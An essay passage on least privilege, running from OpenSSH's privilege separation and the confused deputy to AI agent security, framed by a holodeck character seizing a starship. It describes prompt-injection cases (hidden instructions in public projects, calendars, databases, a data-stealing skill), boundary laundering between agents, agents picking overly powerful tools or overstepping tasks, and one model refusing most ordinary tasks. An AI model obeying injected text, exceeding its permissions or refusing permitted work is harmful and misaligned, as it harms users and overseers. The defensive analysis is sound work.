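The monitor shuts down if it receives any other request. It also returns only a signature, never the server's private key, so an attacker who takes over the unprivileged process cannot steal the key and impersonate the server later. The monitor is a command broker, a program that checks every request to a protected control and passes on only those allowed.

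Provos and colleagues counted how much code ran with and without privilege after the split. Including outside libraries for encryption and compression, 17,589 lines, or 68 per cent, ran without privilege, and 8,391 lines ran with it. Of OpenSSH's own code, 75 per cent ran without privilege. If errors are spread evenly, about two thirds of them would no longer give an attacker extra rights. That estimate is rough, but the code attackers can reach most easily, which reads strangers' data, runs without privilege.

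The five past flaws that the paper discusses are better evidence. They include an arithmetic error in the code that processed network packets and a fault in an outside compression library that inspecting OpenSSH's own code would not have found. Privilege separation would have stopped all five from giving an attacker superuser rights, including some that were unknown when the programmers implemented it.

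Adding privilege separation to OpenSSH required changing only about 950 of its 44,000 existing lines and adding about 3,000. A login with compression took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775, a difference well within the variation between runs. According to OpenSSH's documentation, privilege separation is now mandatory.

An attacker who takes over the unprivileged process can still use up the computer's memory or open connections to other machines on the local network. They can also send the monitor malformed requests, hoping to find an error in it, so Provos and colleagues kept the list of requests short and urged careful inspection of the code that handles them.

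### The confused deputy

OpenSSH's monitor can identify acceptable requests because each belongs to a known stage of a login. The problem is harder for a program that uses both its own rights and its user's rights in the same task. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about such a program at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

The program was a compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run. A user could name a file to receive extra debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in the system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there, including the company's billing records. A user who had learned the name of the billing file told the compiler to send the debugging output to it. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the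 output replaced the bills.

Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program led into using its own powers for someone who lacks them. Its code was correct when it was written but became unsafe when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra right, and nobody could have seen this without examining every place where the compiler wrote to a file.

An access list, which records who may use each file, would have solved only part of the problem. Tymshare could have let the compiler write to the statistics file and nothing else in the directory. That would have protected the bills, but a user could still have overwritten the statistics file by naming it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system has the same information in that case as when the compiler records its own statistics: which compiler is running, which user ran it, and which file it is writing to. A list based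 only on who is writing and to which file must therefore allow both writes or refuse both, although only the compiler's statistics should be allowed.

A capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and gives the right to use it in a stated way. With capabilities, Tymshare would give the compiler a token for writing to the statistics file, and each user would supply a token for their own output file instead of typing its name. A user with no right to the billing file would have no token for it. The compiler would use the user's token for debugging output and its own for statistics, so the two requests would no longer look the same.

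Tymshare first tried letting the compiler state whose authority it was using for each request. This solved the problem with the billing file, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy found that the rules for opening a file had grown to include fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Hardy reports that the capability-based systems the team later built were usually smaller than comparable ones based on access lists, because capabilities replaced many separate mechanisms. However, Hardy was assessing the team's own product and gives no measurements.

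A manager can read an access list to see who may open a file, and can cross out a name to revoke access, but it is harder to trace every copy of a capability token or take one back. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that lists take longer to search, while tokens need protection against forgery and careless sharing. Most real systems use both. In OpenSSH, for example, the monitor checks the list of accounts when a user logs in, then opens a terminal and passes the unprivileged process a token for that terminal alone.

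The *Enterprise* computer was also a confused deputy when it used its own powers over the ship to carry out La Forge's request for an opponent.

### Stopping bad data from moving up

Even a program with few rights can do harm if a more important program trusts its output. In 1977 Ken Biba proposed a rule against this in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. Every program and every piece of data gets an integrity level, which reflects how much harm tampering with it could do. Young, in *Modeling Integrity*, gives the strict version of the rule, where *i* is the level:

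a program may write to data only if *i*(data) ≤ *i*(program)

a program may read data only if *i*(program) ≤ *i*(data)

Suppose a bus has brakes at level 3, a route planner at level 2 and passenger screens at level 1. The screens can't write to the brake settings because 3 is greater than 1. The limit on reading is necessary because the screens could otherwise write a false speed limit into a level 1 file that the braking program later read. If a program reads one file and writes to another, the two conditions together give:

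*i*(file written) ≤ *i*(program) ≤ *i*(file read)

The information therefore never reaches a higher level than the one where it started, however many programs pass it on. The same rule prevents a program from commanding another at a higher level.

In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed why a car's entertainment system should not be able to rewrite a component that can command the brakes. They broke into a Jeep Cherokee's entertainment system over the mobile network and used it to replace the software on a chip connected to the car's internal network, which let them send commands that interfered with the transmission and the brakes. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

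The strict rule, followed to the letter, would make many useful systems impossible. A bus could not respond to a passenger's stop button, and OpenSSH's monitor could not accept requests from the process that reads strangers' data. The MITRE report considered two looser policies. One lets a program read anything but relies on the program to check the data. The other lowers a program's level whenever it reads less trusted data. The report acknowledges that this second policy has "rather disagreeable behavior", because a program can lose access to files it needs and must restart to get it back. According to Young, only the strict version had much lasting influence. In practice, designers make a few exceptions to it and handle each with a small, carefully checked program that accepts requests in a fixed form and rejects everything else.

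### How separation breaks down

Any program that enforces a boundary can contain errors. In 2015 researchers found a flaw called VENOM in a widely used program for running virtual machines. The flaw was in code that simulated a floppy disk drive, which hardly anyone still needed, and it could let an attacker break out of a virtual machine and into the computer running it. Processors can have flaws too. One called Meltdown, published in 2018, let ordinary programs on many Intel processors read the kernel's memory. It did not let them change that memory, but it could reveal passwords and keys that would let an attacker do so.

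Shared services can also connect parts that are otherwise separate. A company may run its payroll and building controls on different machines, but if both use the same administrator password, someone who steals it can get into both. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended sharing as little as possible between users, because every shared mechanism is a possible path from one to another.

In 2017 attackers got past the separation between the control and safety systems at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Ordinary computers ran the plant's processes, and separate safety controllers would shut those processes down if, for example, the pressure rose too high. The attackers moved through the plant's network to a workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers, and from there installed malicious software, later named Triton, on the controllers. They could then have secretly disabled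 a shutdown meant to prevent an accident.

Each controller had a physical key switch. With the switch in the "run" position, the controller was not supposed to accept a new program, but the key had been left in the programming position, so this command lock did not block the attack. In August 2017, a check that compared the programs on a controller's duplicate processors failed, and the controller's fail-safe design shut down part of the plant. The investigation of that false stop led to the discovery of the attack.

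A physical key is a good lock for a safety controller because nobody can turn it remotely. But it gives no protection while it is in the wrong position, and engineers may leave it there to avoid walking to the cabinet for every change. The plant's operators can remove the key after each job and set an alarm that sounds whenever the switch is moved out of "run". Keeping the programming workstation disconnected from the wider network would remove the path the attackers used.

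### Permissions nobody needed

A key left in the programming position is an example of a permission that outlasts its task. Cloud software has the same problem on a large scale. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) examined 789 open-source applications that run as small functions on Amazon's cloud. On average, an application had 418.75 permissions, but its code appeared to need only 1.55.

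The researchers found excess permissions in only 47.7 per cent of the applications, so a minority of very broad grants probably accounts for most of that gap. Developers can write an asterisk instead of listing permissions, and for Amazon's file storage service a single asterisk grants all 106 actions. The figures also rely on a program that reads source code to estimate which permissions an application needs, and it may miss some. But the main finding doesn't depend on precise counts, since an application that needs two permissions and has hundreds is far from least privilege.

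One application in the study managed a list of tasks. Its five functions shared six permissions, although each needed only one. The function that displayed the list could also delete tasks, so an attacker who took it over could have erased them all. Yeboah-Duako and Datta found that applications with one policy for all their functions had far more excess permissions than those with a policy for each function. Writing separate policies takes more work, which helps explain why developers avoid it.

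AI agents can have too many permissions as well, and they sometimes choose a more powerful tool than they need. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three limited tools and three more powerful ones, all of which could do the job. Six of the models used a powerful tool in more than 30 per cent of the tasks. The rate was 64.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10 per cent for Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-5.2. Companies have since released more capable models, so current rates may differ.

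The problem got worse when the researchers made some of the limited tools return temporary faults, such as a lost connection. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 tasks, but it chose one in 13 tasks after trying one limited tool and in 35 after trying two. Telling the model to prefer limited tools helped less once tools began to fail, so an operator who wants to rule this out has to withhold the powerful tool.

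Add-ons can also make an agent do more than its user asked. In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 68,312 "skills", packages of instructions and code that people install to give agents new abilities. Of these, 6,590, or nearly 10 per cent, took actions that at least one realistic task did not permit or require. One skill, meant to track periods of concentrated work and draw a chart, also contained instructions for the agent to send the report, details of the computer and its command history to an outside account on the messaging service Telegram.

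### Limits that people can live with

Narrow permissions are safer, but they interrupt people more often. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) illustrates this with a coding agent connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store their work. The agent needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one project, but a common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can open. In a "confused deputy" attack reported in 2025, a stranger's instructions, hidden in a public project, led an agent to use its user's rights to copy material from private projects and publish it.

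A token limited to reading the one project would have prevented this. But the user's next task might be to repair some code, which requires write permission, and the one after that might involve another project. If the agent has to request each new permission, the user may stop reading the requests. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. Many of those requests were probably reasonable, so the figure doesn't measure carelessness, but a person who approves nearly every request is likely to miss the occasional one they should refuse.

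Having users write the rules in advance does not seem to solve the problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a trial with 113 people who had no professional background in software. Those who wrote their own rules saw fewer prompts than those who approved actions one at a time, but their rules blocked fewer unwanted actions than either individual approval or an automatic mode. Writing rules also did not reliably save time overall. Professional administrators might write better rules, but most agent users are not administrators.

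Parkinson and colleagues propose giving an agent few permissions to start with and letting it borrow more for a limited time. Each loan uses up part of a budget. Permission to write costs more than permission to read, and the price rises as the agent approaches a combination that the organisation's security team has forbidden. One such combination is reading untrusted material, seeing private data and being able to send information out or make changes. If an agent already has a fraction *φ* of the forbidden combination, the price is multiplied by:

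1 ÷ (1 − *φ*)

The multiplier is 1.5 with one of the three elements and 3 with two. The system never grants the third. Returning a permission doesn't reset the count, because an agent that has read a private file still has the contents in its working memory. The count resets only when the owner starts a new session and the system discards that memory.

The owner would make fewer decisions with this method, but someone would still have to decide how much of the budget each permission uses and list the forbidden combinations. If the budget is too small, the agent will keep stopping to ask for more, and if it is too large, the agent can hold powerful permissions longer than it needs to. Parkinson and colleagues have yet to test whether agents can finish ordinary work within such a budget.

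## Keeping a simulated character away from the ship's controls

A simulated character is a person portrayed by software, and its words and actions are output of that software. Unlike an AI agent, which is supposed to work for its user even if it has too many permissions, a simulated character may be meant to work against the user, for example as the villain in a game. The designer has to let the software play a convincing enemy without giving that enemy any real power.

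### How Moriarty took the ship

Moriarty had no powers of his own, so his orders could reach the ship only if the holodeck's software passed them on. In the first takeover, the software most likely treated a character's request like a user's and carried it out with its own access to the ship. It had already let him summon the arch, which was meant for users.

La Forge's order made this worse because it set a goal but no limit on computing power, time or the systems the computer could use. According to Reactor, the computer had to make Moriarty conscious to create an opponent able to defeat Data. La Forge could have asked for the best possible opponent within the room's usual share of computing power, with no access to anything outside the room.

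Ordinary office software can overreach in the same way. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that processes invoices and notices that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse. It tries to renew the subscription so it can keep working. The payment may be within its spending limit, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do.

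The second takeover began with a false emergency. According to Reactor, the simulated ship was approaching two colliding planets when its command functions shut down, and Moriarty gave the crew five hours to meet his demands. Picard spoke his codes to regain control, though he had not yet lost it. Stricter checks on the codes or on Picard's identity would not have helped, because both were genuine and he lacked a trusted path to the real computer.

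Data discovered the deception through small errors. The transporter had no record of a test he had just run, and the simulated La Forge used the wrong hand. A better simulation would have made neither mistake, so a crew can't rely on spotting such errors. Moriarty had no trusted path either, and he later returned control of the ship from a simulated shuttle.

### Characters played by language models

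Game developers can now have a language model play a character by giving it a description, such as "a Victorian criminal mastermind", and the scene so far. The model then writes what the character says next. The character exists only in that text and has no account, password or permissions of its own unless the surrounding system gives it some. In a simple design, one model writes the villain's speech, narrates the scene and answers the player, all with the same permissions.

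Words in the scene can become commands if the model can also call tools. A tool call is text, usually a function name and a few values, that a program outside the model reads and carries out. Suppose a developer gives the model one tool for dimming the lights in the game and, for convenience, another for shutting down the game's servers. When the villain threatens to plunge the world into darkness, the model might call either. It could shut down the servers without any hostile aim, because doing so may be a plausible next step in the story.

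The developer can keep the character from controlling the ship by running it separately and sending its output only to the loudspeakers and the program that draws the scene. If the character says "I now command this vessel", the line is played as dialogue and has no effect on the ship's controls.

Outsiders can also cause harmful tool calls on purpose. In prompt injection, someone puts instructions into text that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user.

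### Instruction ranking and design patterns

One defence is to train the model to rank instructions by source, with the developer's rules first, the user's requests second, and text from web pages and tools last. This makes attacks less likely to succeed, but an attacker can still try to mislead the model that applies the ranking. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that defences based on what a model has learned give no firm guarantee.

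Ranking helps even less with a character's own plans. The software produced Moriarty's scheme itself, rather than taking it from a stranger's text, while carrying out an order from La Forge, an authorised user.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents built on the current kind of language model can be reliably safe. They recommend restricting what an agent can do so that untrusted text it has read cannot trigger harmful actions, and they describe six ways to do this.

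| Pattern | How the agent works | What an attacker may still manage |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | It picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | A wrong choice from the list |
| Plan then execute | It fixes its list of actions before reading outside text | Changing the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A wrong answer about the attacker's own document |
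| Dual model | One model plans and never reads outside text, and another reads it but has no tools | Changing what the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | It writes a program that calls tools and reading models, then runs it | Changing the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | It drops the user's words before composing its reply | A bad first step, taken before it drops them |

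The action selector suits a holodeck character, who could take only the actions on a list, such as opening doors and lighting lamps. The designer still has to choose the list carefully, because harmless actions can combine into a harmful one. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an assistant commits to using only the commands for finding and moving files, but an injected instruction could still lead it to find sensitive files and move them to a public drive.

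### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a detailed version of the code-then-execute pattern. Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss. A planning model, which sees only the request and a description of the tools, writes a short program that reads the calendar, has a second model format the text, and sends the result to the boss. The second model has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.

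The planning model never receives the calendar's contents, so an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a calendar entry can reach only the second model. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper on extending CaMeL, explains that the instruction can then change the value of a variable in the program but can't control the planning model. The boss might receive a false schedule, but the program will not send a second email to the attacker.

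The attacker could still do harm if the program took the recipient's address from an untrusted document. CaMeL therefore tags each value with information such as where it came from and who may see it, and the interpreter checks the tags against a policy before every tool call. A policy might forbid sending private notes to anyone who isn't allowed to read them. The tags are called capabilities, although they describe data and do not work like Hardy's tokens.

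Restricting an agent's network access is a weaker protection. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if the agent is allowed to send email at all, an injected instruction can still leak private data in a plausible message.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests, with comparable task performance. In 2026 reruns, CaMeL was still secure, but its task performance suffered more. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a rival system, completed 59 but let a few attacks through. SecureClaw's developers ran this comparison and had to adapt CaMeL for it, which may account for part of the gap.

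Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with newer models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, which one agent divided among four specialised agents. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures happened because the planning model has to write its program before seeing any data. If the task turns out to need another step, an ordinary agent can add it, but CaMeL can follow only the paths already in the program.

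### When agents pass messages to each other

Protecting each agent separately doesn't protect the whole system. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague named Julie on Slack. One agent coordinated the work, a second read the database and a third sent messages, each protected by CaMeL. The researchers had hidden an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

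The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted, and their programs did not change. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent's planning model read the hidden instruction and added the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prevented it by giving agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data that the receiving agent's planning model can't read.

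They then ran 949 attacks on each model in each arrangement, using a version of AgentDojo adapted for groups of agents.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With separate channels as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

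The separate channels lowered task success on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 percentage points, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. GPT-5.5 may still need protection despite its zero without CaMeL, because Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks that adapt to the model have succeeded against every leading model tested in a large public competition. Fable 5's low figure may partly reflect caution, because it refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks even without an attack.

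In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found a different failure when they ran CaMeL without its policies. Asked to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the agent wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named, which gave control to the file's author. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. Randori, another system they tested, came close to perfect security with no loss of task performance.

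Even the best of these systems can't settle some cases. If a user tells an agent to make the payment described in a document, and an attacker wrote the document, the user has ordered the payment the attacker wanted. Garby and colleagues found that four independently designed systems had trouble with the same few cases, and they see this as a limit of the whole approach.

A holodeck controller must also keep watching the room to respond to its visitors. Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen have the same problem, since they normally choose each step after seeing the result of the last one. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planning model write a complete plan in advance, with branches for what might appear on the screen. This approach used about 1.9 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, and the strongest extra check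 raised that to about 6.6 times.

An attacker could still steer the agent into the wrong branch. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie consent notice. Another, which Foerster and colleagues call a pixel attack, got past even their strongest check. A character might similarly influence which branch a holodeck controller follows, so no branch should contain a command that affects the whole ship.

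Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives a simple way to decide what such a controller may do. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside

Under Meta's rule, an agent that needs to process untrusted input, change things and access sensitive systems should have human supervision. Parkinson and colleagues' permission budget forbids a similar combination. A holodeck controller has to listen to visitors and characters and change the scenery, so the rule means it must not have access to sensitive systems. The *Enterprise*'s holodeck evidently had that access.

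### A permission table for the holodeck

In a safer holodeck, one program would play the characters and another, the room controller, would run the scenery. Neither would have a direct connection to the ship's controls. A command broker, running on its own computer beside those controls, would apply this table. Putting the broker there follows OpenAI's advice to place a check as close as possible to the effect it limits.

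| Sender | Change scenery | End the simulation | Read ship status | Alter attitude | Transfer command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | From a fixed list | No | No | No | No |
| Visitor | Yes | Yes, by a physical control | Alarms only | No | No |
| Room controller | Yes, within a budget | Yes | Alarms only | No | No |
| Bridge officer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the bridge | No |
| Captain with a second officer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the bridge | Yes, by a trusted path |

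The broker identifies the sender by the connection a request arrives on, not by anything the request contains. Otherwise a character could gain a visitor's rights by claiming to be a visitor. Officers count as visitors while they are in the room, so even the captain can't steer the ship from there. The budget limits the controller's share of the ship's computing power, so an order like La Forge's would produce the best opponent possible within that limit.

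Visitors need a stop that the software can't imitate or block. They could put on a wristband with a stop button before they enter. A button on the wall wouldn't be enough, because the holodeck could draw a false one or hide the real one behind a simulated bookcase. The band would work like a crane operator's wireless stop, with a receiver outside the room that the room's computer couldn't access. The simulation would end if the receiver lost the signal from any band in use, even if the software had blocked it by enclosing a visitor in a simulated vault.

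The bands would also expose a false exit. Moriarty's trick worked because Picard believed he had left the holodeck. A visitor who thinks they are outside will take off the band, which then stops transmitting. The receiver ends the simulation unless staff at the real door have signed the band back in. The bands would sometimes stop a simulation by mistake, but this would only interrupt a game.

The power shouldn't go off at once, because a visitor may be standing on a simulated cliff. A simple fixed circuit should first remove the characters and their weapons, then lower the visitors to the floor and cut the power, like a category 1 stop on a factory machine. This would have left Moriarty's hostage standing in an empty room. A visitor who is tied up can't press a button, so officers outside also need a way to end the simulation. Virtual reality users already have a good physical stop, because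 they can take off the headset.

Ending a simulation may not take away the powers it has gained. OpenAI makes the same point about agents, for which stopping a task and cancelling its credentials are separate operations. In the second episode, an engineer named Barclay puts Moriarty's program back into storage, but it returns to the holodeck by itself after he leaves. Stopping the program should therefore also cancel any permissions lent to the holodeck, and only a person outside it should be able to restart the program.

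### Three requests

If Moriarty calls for the arch, the request reaches the broker over the characters' connection. The room's controls aren't on the list of things a character may change, so the broker refuses and records the attempt. But the room's microphones can also pick up Moriarty's voice from the loudspeakers, and the software could imitate a visitor's voice. The arch should therefore open only when a visitor presses a second button on their wristband.

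Moriarty then asks for control of the ship's attitude. The broker refuses, so he tries to persuade the room controller to ask for him. This is boundary laundering again, and it might fool the controller completely. But the broker refuses the controller's request too, because it arrives on the room's connection, which isn't authorized to change the ship's attitude. The visitors may see stars move past a simulated window while the real ship stays on course.

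Finally, Picard speaks his command codes in a simulated engine room. The computer he is talking to is part of the simulation, so the broker doesn't receive the codes directly. The holodeck's software can record the codes and forward them, but they too arrive on the room's connection. The broker rejects them and warns the real bridge that someone in the holodeck has given away command codes.

Removing spoken codes entirely would be safer. The captain and a second officer could each approve a transfer on a signing device with its own screen, like those some banks give customers to confirm payments. The devices should stay outside the room. If Picard is unsure whether the bridge he is on is real, he can press the button on his wristband and see whether the bridge disappears.

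### Rules for real ships

Software can already steer some real ships. In May 2026, the safety committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for them, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). The code took effect on 1 July but is not mandatory. The agency expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would come into force on 1 January 2032. The current code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), so it would not cover a passenger ship with a simulation room.

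Much of the code would still suit the *Enterprise*. Under its text in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), autonomous systems used for other purposes should not endanger the one that navigates. The means of overriding the navigation system should be simple, independent of that system and able to give a person control immediately. The wristband follows the same principle, although it stops the simulation instead of steering the ship.

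Under the code, a ship should also have exactly one human master at all times, so Moriarty could not be master. The master has to be on board if anyone else is. Before command passes to or within a remote control centre, the new master should have enough time to understand the situation. The permission table is stricter than the code about approval because it requires a second officer, but it should also include this handover time.

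If intruders compromise a remote control centre, the crew or operators should have a separate way to cut off the centre's communications and control. The ship should then enter a planned fallback state, or someone should take control from another place. It should reconnect only after people have confirmed that the centre is secure. The bridge crew could treat a hijacked holodeck the same way, disconnecting it and ignoring its messages until they have inspected it.

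The IMO code mostly sets goals and lets designers decide how to meet them. Two rules from the International Association of Classification Societies, whose members inspect and certify ships, are more specific about networks. These rules, UR E26 and UR E27, apply to ships contracted for construction from 1 July 2024, including passenger ships on international voyages. E26 covers the ship as a whole. It requires builders to group computer systems into security zones, allow only expressly permitted traffic between them, and physically separate the zones that contain safety functions from the others. Builders must also make it possible to cut a zone's network connections.

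E27 covers individual systems and includes rules on identifying users, with stronger authentication for people who connect through an untrusted network. Under these rules, a holodeck and the attitude control would belong in separate zones, and the command broker could be placed at the boundary between them. The boundary can stop an order sent from the holodeck, but not one that an officer gives on the bridge at a character's request.

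### What the design cannot prevent

Moriarty could still persuade an authorised officer to do what he wants. If he convinces the officer on watch that the ship must turn to avoid a collision, the broker will pass on the order because it comes from the right person at the right console. This resembles the payment that Garby and colleagues' systems could not settle, because the officer orders what the character wants.

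The second officer should be someone who hasn't been in the room with Moriarty, because anyone who has may believe the same story. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions.

The broker can limit the damage by allowing transfers of command only to named human officers. If Moriarty won over the captain, the captain could not hand him the ship but could still steer it where Moriarty asked. A waiting period would give the crew time to reconsider a transfer, but it would be dangerous for attitude changes because the ship may need to avoid a real collision.

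Maintenance staff are another weak point. Barclay came across Moriarty's stored program while repairing a minor fault and ran it. A technician who can edit the permission table could give a character access to the ship by mistake, or because the character asked. Engineers can reduce this risk by testing unfamiliar programs in a room with no connection to the ship and by requiring a second person to approve changes to the table.

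Finally, visitors can leave the holodeck with false beliefs. A captain who saw a convincing reactor failure there might return to the bridge and order an evacuation. The crew can guard against this by checking the ship's own instruments before acting on anything the captain learned in the simulation.
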